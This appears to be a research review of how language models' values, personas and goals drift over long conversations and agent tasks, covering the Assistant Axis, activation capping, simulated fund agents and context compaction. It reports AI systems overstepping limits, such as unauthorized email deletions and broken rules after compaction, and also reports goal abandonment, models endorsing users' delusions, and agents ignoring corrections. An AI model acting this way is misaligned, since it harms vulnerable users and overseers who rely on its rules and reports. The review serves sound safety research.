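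A third method cut drift by 87%. A separate model compared the character's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote an instruction about whichever symptoms had become too weak or too strong. This model used the same symptom list as the raters, so part of the method's advantage may come from targeting what the raters measured.

Leins and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models still describe their character correctly when asked, even after their unprompted behaviour has drifted. The instruction evidently still reaches the model but has less effect when the user doesn't ask about the character. Attention decay also can't explain why a model with no system prompt left its default character in the Assistant Axis experiments described below.

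### The model's own earlier replies

A network trained to continue text tends to continue the patterns in that text, including those in its own replies. If one reply is slightly more flattering than usual, it becomes an example for the next. To isolate this effect, researchers have to change the model's replies and keep the user's messages the same.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one, using five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. A simulated user revealed a task, such as a mathematics problem or a database query, one piece at a time. The researchers then replayed the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264, the score rose by 0.069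 with the single word and by 0.068 when the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply, so the content of the earlier replies had lowered the scores, rather than their length.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. Luck alone would produce some improvements, because the conversations were chosen for having gone badly and each got about six attempts. But in a control with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply helped more than only generating the later replies again.

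A model's own words can thus change what it does later, though the average effect is small and comes from a few turns. The experiment measured task performance, but the same replay would work for values. A researcher could take a long conversation after which a model answers dilemmas differently, make the model's replies neutral, and ask the dilemmas again. If the shift disappeared, the model's replies must have caused it.

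### Agreement with the user

*Model vs. User* provides the most direct evidence on the user's influence. It used a probe to score the values expressed in each reply over ten turns. With no instructions, all three assistant models favoured universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) over power, and self-direction over security. When a simulated user argued for one side, the assistant's expressed values generally moved towards it. Arguing for power could reverse the average preference for universalism, but arguing for security could not reverse the stronger preference for self-direction.

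The researchers used prompts or changes to the assistant's activations to steer it against the user. In 39 of 48 comparisons, the assistant followed whichever side, the user or the steering, matched the model's original preference. A model's existing priorities therefore limit how far it follows a user.

The probe may overstate the user's influence. It uses activations from the end of each reply, which depend on the whole conversation, so its scores may partly reflect values that the user, rather than the model, expressed. The researchers did not check the scores against human judgements of the conversations.

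Models do not always give way to the user. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) asked three small open-weight models about climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how much doubt the user expressed. On climate, strong doubt made Llama-3.1-8B use almost three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen2.5-7B also asserted it more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B barely reacted. After five turns of growing pressure, Llama's average had hardly moved, but its statements of fact had become weaker and its corrections of myths stronger. The study measured scientific claims rather than values, but it shows how an average can hide opposite changes within one conversation.

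### How Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis

The remaining explanation is that a conversation can draw a model into another character. Lu and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, which ranged from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers then used another model to filter out replies that were not in character.

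Averaging the activations over the remaining replies gave a vector for each role. The researchers made another vector from the model's ordinary replies to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between them:

v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors).

To check that v was not an artefact of the subtraction, they also found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, this second direction ran from fantastical characters to assistant-like professions, and it closely resembled v.

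Qwen normally introduced itself as a language model even when prompted to act as a debugger, but steering its activations along v, away from the assistant end, made it claim to be a human developer called Alex Carter. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. In models without post-training, steering towards the assistant end produced more descriptions of helpful human professions. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly out of characters the model had already learned.

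### Drift in four kinds of conversation

To see how the default character changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations, and philosophical discussions about AI. Each combination of models produced 100 conversations per domain, of up to 15 turns each. The model under test had no system prompt.

Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models away from the assistant end, whichever model played the user, while coding and writing conversations kept them close to it. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model in its usual character. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away from that character.

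Moving along the axis changes the model's character, but not always in a harmful way. The researchers tested how this movement relates to harmful replies in two-turn exchanges. The first turn assigned one of the 275 roles and asked a harmless question, and the second made one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. Distance therefore accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful replies (the correlations squared), and most of it depended on something else, such as the role itself. Angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant end, but demons gave more harmful answers.

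The test used assigned roles and only two turns, so it does not show how often drift in a long conversation leads to harm. Individual conversations show that drift can lead to harm. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Llama, which gradually began to claim a special bond and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen called a user whose family was worried about them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". These conversations are closer to the use of a companion app than the two-turn test is, but they are only examples and cannot be used to estimate a rate.

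### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models from leaving the assistant character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and an activation lies at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the activation to 5. If the activation lies at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping therefore leaves activations already in the normal range unchanged, unlike ordinary steering, which pushes every activation.

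The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they recorded while building the axis, which was close to the default assistant's average position. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that used a harmful character to get around refusal, the cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

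They chose the layers and the threshold using the same prompts, so the 60% is probably somewhat optimistic. That figure also covers short jailbreaks, not gradual drift. The evidence for long conversations is a handful of replays in which the capped model answered the original user messages. In these, Llama recognised the attached user's distress and encouraged contact with other people, and Qwen stopped endorsing the other user's delusions.

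### Role-play that fades towards the assistant

A model assigned a character tends to drift back toward its default answers over a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and a vampire, for over 100 rounds. They tested the models at ten points in each conversation by placing the conversation up to that point before the test questions. As the conversations grew longer, the models' answers to a personality questionnaire fitted the character less and became more like their answers without an assigned character. Every conversation fit within the model's context window, so the instruction to play the character had not been cut off.

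At first, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the default assistant did. This difference shrank as the characters faded, so drift made the models safer on this measure. However, the models that had spent the conversation answering interview questions in character also refused more harmless requests.

Models drifted from their assigned characters faster when the user brought ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user interviewed the characters about themselves. This fits the Assistant Axis results, in which ordinary tasks kept models in the assistant character. In both studies, models seem to move towards whatever character suits the recent messages. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some drift even in the interviews, which called for the assigned character throughout, so the instructions' weakening influence or the model's own replies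 probably contributed too.

### Whether drift accumulates

If a hundred turns move a model no further than ten do, long conversations need no special protection. A simple equation covers the possibilities:

D(t+1) = a D(t) + b,

where D(t) is the drift after t turns, b is the push from each new turn, and a is the share of existing drift that carries over. With b = 0.1 and no drift at the start, the results are:

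| Carry-over | 1 turn | 5 turns | 15 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a = 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| a = 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10 |

With no carry-over (a = 0), drift depends only on the latest turn. With a = 0.8, it settles at b/(1 − a), or 0.5. With full carry-over (a = 1), it keeps growing as long as the push continues. Once the push ends, drift disappears at once if a is 0, shrinks by a fifth each turn if a is 0.8, and stays where it is if a is 1.

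Lu and colleagues' results point to little carry-over from one reply to the next (a low a). They used the meaning of 15,000 user messages to predict where the model's next reply would lie on the Assistant Axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The 10% figure is compatible with low carry-over because consecutive messages tend to resemble each other, which leaves little change to explain. For example, if the latest message alone determined 65% of the variance in position, the rest was random, and the effects of consecutive messages correlated at 0.5, the message would explain about 12% of the change.

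The high figure doesn't prove that *a* is zero, though. Every message in a philosophy conversation is likely to be philosophical, so the latest one also indicates what came before it.

In contrast, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, conclude that moral drift is cumulative. They report that deviation grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3. But every round added a new source of pressure, such as a deadline or a conflict of interest, so the experiment cannot distinguish drift that carries over between rounds from a response to growing pressure. If the push grows by 0.1 each round and nothing carries over, drift reaches 1.5 after 15 rounds, the same as in the table for a constant push with full carry-over.

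One of the paper's drift measures also adds up the distance between each reply's scores and the next, so the total can never fall. If a model's scores alternated between 0 and 0.1 for 15 steps, its total drift would be 1.5, even though it was never more than 0.1 from where it began. The scores count signs of toxic wording, unsafe advice and refusal, which are narrower than values. The results tables also contain algebraic symbols in place of numbers. The study is therefore weak evidence that drift accumulates.

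*Drift No More?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that drift levelled off in runs of about ten turns, in which models rewrote text or played customers, and that reminders lowered the level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper measures drift as the gap between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 reading the same conversation. Two different models have such a gap from the first turn, and it would stay the same if the conversation shifted both models' probabilities in the same way.

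Another weakness of the paper's statistical test is that random error makes drift look more self-limiting than it is. The test treats drift as self-limiting if high readings tend to precede falls. Random error produces the same pattern, because a reading that is too high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had two copies of the same model debate controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. Replies from different models began in much the same region of this numerical space, then moved towards a different region for each model. The researchers call these regions attractors, meaning states that a conversation settles into regardless of its topic.

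The separation score exceeded 1 for every model, but its formula guarantees this. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, so two identical sets of replies would score 2. Repeated runs are better evidence because they ended in similar regions even with different random seeds. The measurements cover style and content, not values, and don't show whether the replies had stopped changing by turn 20.

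The equation gives an attractor when *a* is below 1, but some conversations seem to amplify themselves before they settle. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report that over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to almost wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied with slightly more enthusiasm than its partner had shown. That would keep *a* above 1 until the conversation reached an extreme it could not exceed.

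### How to reconcile the results

These studies disagree partly because they measure drift from different reference points and under different pressure. A single experiment could resolve much of the disagreement. The user would push equally hard in every turn, and the researcher would compare each readout with the same model's first readout. The conversation would need to run well beyond five turns, because at that point the curves for a = 0.8 and a = 1 are only 0.16 apart. The user would then change to a neutral subject, and the researcher would estimate a from how quickly the readout moved back toward its starting value. As a second test, the researcher could put the same final message after short and long histories. If a is zero, the history should make no difference.

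One of Lu and colleagues' conversations resembles the first test. They gave Qwen the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request in half the samples. Qwen's steered values changed even faster in *Model vs. User*. When a prompt favoured self-direction and the user argued for security, its score fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the second, and stayed in that range.

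These examples suggest that a is usually well below 1 within the model, but drift can still accumulate in a real conversation because the user reacts to the model. Suppose nothing carries over inside the model, but each user message pushes it by 0.1 plus 80% of the drift in its previous reply. Drift then follows the a = 0.8 curve exactly. This could happen when a model encourages a delusion and the user returns with a stronger version of it. Replaying fixed user messages, as Lu and colleagues did with capping, removes this feedback, so it can underestimate drift with real users.

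### Values in simulated societies

Researchers also use models to simulate populations, where small changes in many individuals could alter the whole. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* simulated about 1,200 people and placed each on two value scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from survival to self-expression. These simulated people held about 4,000 conversations on topics such as unemployment benefits and AI in education. After each conversation, the software saved a summary, which the simulated person carried into the next one.

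Only 2% to 7% of the simulated people drifted, depending on the model, but more than half did not express their assigned values in their first two conversations. In a population of 1,200, over 600 people would be misplaced from the start and at most 84 would drift later. People with moderate values tended to end up on the traditional and survival sides, and some combinations of values that are rare in the real survey became common.

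The low drift rate is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because each scale had only three levels, so smaller changes would not count, and the summaries removed most of the text that might have influenced later replies. The result mainly concerns whether assigned values persist from one conversation to the next, and it provides little evidence about how a hundred uninterrupted turns would affect a model's own values.

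### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged a related problem in ChatGPT, whose safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. It said that "parts of the model's safety training" may degrade. The weights do not change during a chat, so degradation here means that the training has less effect on the replies.

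Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations with users who seemed emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. It behaved as intended in 97% of them, up from 50% for the previous version. These tests measure whether a model responds safely to people in distress, not its wider priorities.

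OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that further training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It did not give the rates before the training, so the number of remaining failures is unclear. The training aimed to make the model take more account of earlier messages, since a request that seems harmless alone can be dangerous after signs of distress. A model that answered such a request the same way at turn one and at turn sixty, after the user had shown distress, would respond wrongly in the second case, even though its concern for the user had not changed. A test of value stability that compares replies over a long conversation therefore needs questions whose right answer does not depend on what the user has said.

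## How agents drift from their goals during long tasks

An agent starts a task with an assigned goal, so researchers can measure goal drift by comparing its actions with that goal. It also writes much more of its own context than a chatbot does, and it may work for hours before anyone reads what it has written.

### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts (often by using a tool), and adds the result to its memory. For most language model agents, the memory is the context, a growing record of instructions, actions and results. When the record gets too long, it is shortened by a process developers call compaction. The software pauses the agent and has a language model write a summary, which replaces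 the record (*Slipstream*, 2026).

An agent can drift from its goal at every step of a task. Suppose an operator tells an agent to cut the carbon emissions of an investment fund. If the instruction doesn't specify whether to sell existing shares, the agent has to guess. The agent also reads emails from investors who want higher profits, and these are stored in the same record as the instruction. When it reasons, it divides the job into subgoals, and it may pursue one at the expense of the rest. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a search agent that found the actress it needed in its first search, then ran three more searches on the same film instead of moving on. An agent's actions also stay in the record as examples for later ones, so if the fund's agent makes a few purchases for profit, it may make more. A summary of the record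 may also leave out the goal or replace it with something else.

### The stock-trading experiment

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic test of goal drift. The test put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in. It could not do both, because the profitable companies had high emissions. In each simulated three-month step, the agent received news and forecasts, looked up emissions and traded.

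The researchers scored drift from the assigned goal against a baseline run without any pressure:

drift by action = (share of the budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline run) − (the same share in the test run)

drift by inaction = (share of the final portfolio that conflicts with the goal in the test run) − (the same share in the baseline run)

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, its drift by action is 0.2. Drift by inaction occurs when the agent fails to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds. Negative differences count as zero, so random variation alone can produce a positive average. If each run's difference is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the average score is 0.05.

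In one setting, the agent read emails and news articles over 30 steps that favored the opposite goal but contained no instruction to change. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift by action reached 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. A more emphatic prompt, calling the objective the agent's "one and only goal", nearly eliminated drift. Some of the high scores may reflect the plain wording rather than the pressure. An earlier version of the paper, Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), shows that every baseline run used the emphatic prompt. An agent would therefore count as drifting even if it had balanced profits against emissions from the first step because the plain prompt left room for it.

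Another experiment tested for intrinsification, in which an agent comes to treat a temporary means as its permanent goal. The agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 steps. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of seeking profit, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs. But after the longest profit phase, with emails and articles still in favor of profit, its drift by inaction was 0.72, meaning it ended with about 72 percentage points more of its portfolio in high-emission stocks than in the baseline.

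At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, even in the runs that produced the score of 0.72. The researchers would have missed the problem if they had only asked the agent or only checked what it bought.

Arike and colleagues tested why longer profit phases caused more drift by changing what the agent saw at the switch. Replacing the profit phase with a meaningless message of equal length produced much less drift in almost every case, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. When they emptied the context but kept the portfolio, drift no longer rose with the length of the phase. The record of past profit-seeking therefore mattered more than the complexity of the portfolio, and they conclude that agents mainly continued the pattern of their earlier actions. They tested copying most directly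 by replacing those actions with random text, but the results were only suggestive.

### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents continue the patterns in their record, a good agent might go wrong after taking over from a bad one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with seven newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without a thinking mode. GPT-4o-mini played the weaker agent. They used the same fund, ran each condition with ten random seeds, and scored drift at each step as

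0.5 − 0.5 × (suitable investments − unsuitable investments) / total budget.

The score is 0 when all the money is in suitable stocks and 1 when all of it is in unsuitable ones. It measures current holdings rather than a running total, so it can return to 0 if the agent moves all the money back into suitable stocks.

| Record the model continued | Consistently kept or regained the goal | Drifted, or recovered only partly or inconsistently |
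|---|---|---|
| Its own, during 30 steps of pressure | All seven newer models | None |
| GPT-4o-mini's, after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | The other five |
| GPT-4o-mini's, after a 16-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | The other five |
| GPT-4o-mini's, after a 32-step temporary goal | GPT-5.1 | The other six |

When working from their own records, the newer models did not drift under direct pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. After taking over GPT-4o-mini's drifted run for ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Gemini generally moved further from the goal. Other models recognized the right goal but did not fully carry it out. After a temporary goal ended, they typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, which is drift by inaction.

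A model that takes over from another agent has a harder task because it inherits the portfolio as well as the record. On its own, it only has to keep buying suitable stocks, but after a takeover it also has to sell the unsuitable ones the other agent bought. GPT-5-mini did this consistently only when explicitly told in the prompt that the budget included stocks it already held.

Results from a simulated emergency room also suggest that undoing earlier actions is part of the difficulty. The agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while receiving messages that urged them to prioritize the most severely ill. A new agent could correct the queue just by re-sorting it, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from a pressured GPT-4o-mini. Handing over the portfolio with an empty record, as Arike and colleagues did, would separate the effect of the holdings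 from the effect of the history. The fund takeovers under pressure all began from the same GPT-4o-mini run, and a different run might give different results.

The findings still show that testing a model only on histories it wrote itself can miss how much existing drift carries over. In the equation from the previous section, D(t+1) = a D(t) + b, that carryover is a. A test under direct pressure starts with no drift, so if the pressure adds none (b = 0), drift stays at zero whatever the value of a. A takeover can reveal a because it starts with drift already present. An agent in use could reach that state through a faulty tool, a poor summary or a handover from a cheaper model. *ContextEcho* (2026) has the opposite gap because it tested persona drift in 23 models only on transcripts they had not written.

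### Goals lost in summaries

Compaction can remove part of an assignment. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long programming tasks with three rules: do not copy the reference program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Summaries omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the software explicitly asked for summaries to include lasting constraints. The average across all compactions ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the rise over successive compactions may come from this difference between models, since those that compact more often contribute more of the late summaries.

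In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of requests for features, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can reread its files to find out what it is building, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. Test scores barely reflect the loss, because they mostly measure whether the program works.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what agents do after a rule disappears from their record of the task. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No model broke its rule when it could see the full record. After the record was compacted once, the models broke their rules 30% of the time. Three separate judges examined 81 of the compacted runs and found that agents never broke a rule that had survived compaction,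 but broke 40% of the rules that had been lost.

The quality of the summary mattered more than which agent read it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs after reading its own summaries and in 53% after reading DeepSeek's. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of norms that models also learn in training, such as protecting personal data, by only 6 points, because the weights still encode those norms when a summary omits them.

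An agent may break a rule lost in compaction even after the user restates it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it made unauthorized deletions in 30% of sessions, and in 13% when the user restated the rule. Some of the remaining deletions may have been misunderstandings, because the user's next message was a phrase such as "continue", which an agent could take as permission.

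A summary can also replace a goal. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that most include a request for decisions and next steps. The summarizing model may invent a plan in response, and the agent that reads the summary cannot distinguish that plan from an established fact.

### Losing the commitment and losing the reference

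Arjmandi (2026) argues in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* that goal drift covers two failures with different remedies. In reference loss, which the paper calls binding drift, the context contains both the goal and the things it concerns, but the agent fails to connect them. It might still try to cut the fund's emissions but sell the wrong stocks. In commitment loss, the goal stops guiding the agent's actions, even if the context is short and the goal is prominent. The agent would know which stocks to sell but keep them anyway, much like the models in Menon and colleagues' experiment that recognized the right goal but held on to the old portfolio.

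A reminder should repair reference loss because it puts the goal next to the objects it concerns, so the agent no longer has to link distant pieces of text. It probably won't repair commitment loss, because the agent can already see the goal but doesn't act on it. Arjmandi's remedy is to have ordinary code store a plan that the agent consults before acting.

To tell the failures apart, Arjmandi built a game-playing agent in which each remedy can be switched off separately. One remedy is a display that shows every active goal beside its objects on each turn, and the other is a stored plan. In every version, code works out the plan the complete system would have followed, without showing it to the agent, and compares each action with that plan. An action counts as a reference error if it is the planned action on the wrong object, and as abandonment if it matches neither the planned action nor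 its target.

Turning off the stored plan raised abandonment from 0 to 1.00, the maximum, while reference errors stayed at zero. Turning off the goal display changed neither score. This is weak evidence for the distinction. The main comparison used one game and three runs per version, and only two of the runs without a stored plan produced a score. Code also controlled where the agent's actions landed, which prevented reference errors, so the experiment could not test whether reminders repair them, as they should. An agent that never saw the plan could also depart from it while still pursuing the goal another way. No version completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so it's hard to tell whether any approach was working.

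The theory should also distinguish goals that have vanished from the context from goals that the agent can see but doesn't follow. Arjmandi counts vanished goals as commitment loss, but a reminder can restore them. When Chen put a missing rule back into a summary, GLM-5.1's violation rate fell from 60% to zero.

### Whether goal drift shows unstable values

As GPT-5 mini's drift from efficiency towards security suggested, an agent may drop an instruction because the instruction's pull weakens while the agent's own opposing values stay the same. Suppose an agent obeys when g + v is positive, where g is the pull of the instruction and v is the pull of the agent's own values, which is negative when they oppose the instruction. If a growing record weakens g from 3 to 1 while v stays fixed, the outcome depends on v. With v at −2, the sum falls from 1 to −1 and the agent stops obeying. With v at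 +2, the sum falls from 5 to 3 and the agent continues to obey.

Saebo and colleagues found the same asymmetry with privacy. When the system prompt told GPT-5 mini to pass on raw user data, the model complied until it met code comments in favour of privacy, then violated the instruction almost every time. When the instruction was to protect privacy, opposing comments had almost no effect. Arike and colleagues also found that pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. In the emergency room scenario, an agent that starts treating the most severely ill patients first, against instructions to favour the insured, receives a high drift score but may be acting on very stable values.

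We can't assume stable values either. When Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, it told the user that it was exporting data without anonymizing it. It may have favoured usefulness all along, or the comments may have changed its priorities. Other violations may be mistakes. Even without pressure, some agents broke an instruction that favoured convenience, but a second check, which looked for deliberate violations, did not confirm those cases.

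To separate these explanations, researchers need a measure of the model's values that does not depend on the assigned goal. They could copy the context at several points in the task, remove the instruction from each copy, and ask the model the same value dilemmas. If obedience fell while V(W, Ct) stayed level, the instruction's influence would have weakened. If V(W, Ct) also changed, the task would have changed the values the model expresses. Factual questions about the task would help identify mistakes.

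### Resistance to drift and openness to correction

Menon and colleagues warn that agents with strong resistance to drift "may also lack corrigibility", meaning openness to correction. They add that current agents struggle to pursue a goal over long contexts, which limits the risk of sustained deception, and more persistent agents would not have that limit.

One of their experiments partly tests this worry. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the system prompt to ask for lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did so with thinking enabled. Without thinking, it consistently failed to switch, as did Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.1, which resisted inherited drift best, also readily accepted a new goal, while Qwen3-235B did poorly on both tests. This is probably because both tests reward following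 the current system prompt rather than the pattern of past actions.

In a further test, the system prompt set profit as the goal and the correction came from a user, who directly asked for lower emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. The GPT models behaved correctly if the user had no authority over the fund's goal, but they failed if the user was responsible for correcting the agent. A test of drift should therefore include legitimate corrections as well as pressure, because an agent that ignores every message would otherwise get a perfect score for resistance.

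Openness to correction also has practical benefits. Shen and colleagues trained a separate model to monitor search agents and intervene when they strayed. Its interventions, fewer than one per task on average, raised the agents' average score by 6.66 points, which could not have happened if the agents had ignored them. But these interventions helped the agents do what they were already trying to do, and the reversal experiment only replaced one ordinary investment objective with another. Neither result shows whether an agent would accept a correction that conflicts with its own values.

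## What context and weight changes have in common inside the model

Harmful training data and harmful text in a conversation can both make a model behave badly, though only training changes the weights. If both act on the same part of the network, a model that resists one might also resist the other. Mathematically, any context has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights. Experiments on the directions in which training and context push a model's activations are more useful for judging stability than this equivalence.

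### Context as a temporary weight change

Language models are stacks of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately. Within a block, earlier text can therefore affect a token only through the attention layer.

Suppose the attention layer outputs a list of numbers a for the current token when there is no context, and a + u when there is. The feedforward layer starts by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so with context it computes W(a + u). To get the same result without the context, we need to add a matrix M to the weights such that

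(W + M)a = W(a + u), which simplifies to Ma = Wu.

One solution is

M = (Wu)aᵀ / |a|²,

because aᵀa equals |a|² and cancels the denominator. Every row of M is a multiple of aᵀ, which makes it a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind that isn't zero. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that this is the smallest matrix that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The only condition is that a is not zero.

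For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and u = (0, 0.5). Then Wu is (0, 0.5), |a|² is 1, and M has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0). The new weights W + M have the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and they turn a into (1, 0.5), which is a + u. They leave any input perpendicular to a, such as (0, 1), unchanged.

The computer never calculates M when it runs a model. The result is only that two different calculations would give the same output. M changes with each new token in the context, and Dherin and colleagues show that these changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. They also point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. In a simplified network with hand-picked weights, the steps match real training on a regression problem, but this doesn't show that a chatbot is being trained by its conversations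 in any deeper sense.

### Extension to modern models

The original proof covers a simplified block. In real models, skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so some of the context's effect bypasses the feedforward layer. Normalisation layers also rescale the activations. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to blocks with both features, at any depth and for any token. The extended result includes a second change, to the bias, a constant list of numbers that the feedforward layer adds at the end.

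Many current models, including Gemma and Llama, have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, solved this for Gemma by changing three sets of weights. They made a rank-one change to each of the two parallel matrices at the start of the feedforward layer. They put the rest of the context's effect into a list of scaling factors, each of which multiplies one number in the layer's output.

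Their formula divides by each number in that output, so none can be zero. Very small numbers can require large changes to the scaling factors, which makes the formula unstable when the computer stores numbers at low precision. For example, changing an output of 0.001 by 0.1 requires raising its scaling factor by 100. The researchers offer a more stable alternative.

To cover a whole model, the researchers first run it with the context and record each block's output. They then remove the context and change the first block's weights so that its output matches the recording. The second block then receives the same input it had with the context, so the same method works there and in each later block. A broader version of the theorem covers Llama, Mistral and models that send each token through only some of their feedforward networks. In tests on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters,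 the changed weights reproduced the effect of a prompt almost exactly, but the researchers had to recalculate the weights for every token.

### Why the equivalence does not link the two stabilities

Adding context to a model is equivalent to changing its weights. This equivalence holds for any weights, even the random ones a network has before training, so it applies equally to models whose values never change and models whose values collapse after three turns. We therefore can't use it to predict which models are stable, or to infer that a model whose values survive weight changes will also keep them in long conversations.

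The temporary change is also very different from rounding error. Each token needs its own version of the change. Suppose a second token in the example above has a = (0, 1) and the context moves it by (0.5, 0). The matrix M from the first token has no effect on the second, because the two inputs are perpendicular. The temporary change disappears when the context does, whereas rounding error stays in the weights and affects every token in every conversation.

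A context's equivalent weight change, if it is rank-one, can put all its effect into the one direction that the current token uses, while random rounding error spreads over every direction. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, random error of the same total size typically moves that token's result only 1/√4,096, or 1/64, as much. Their relative sizes are therefore a poor guide to which will affect the model's values more.

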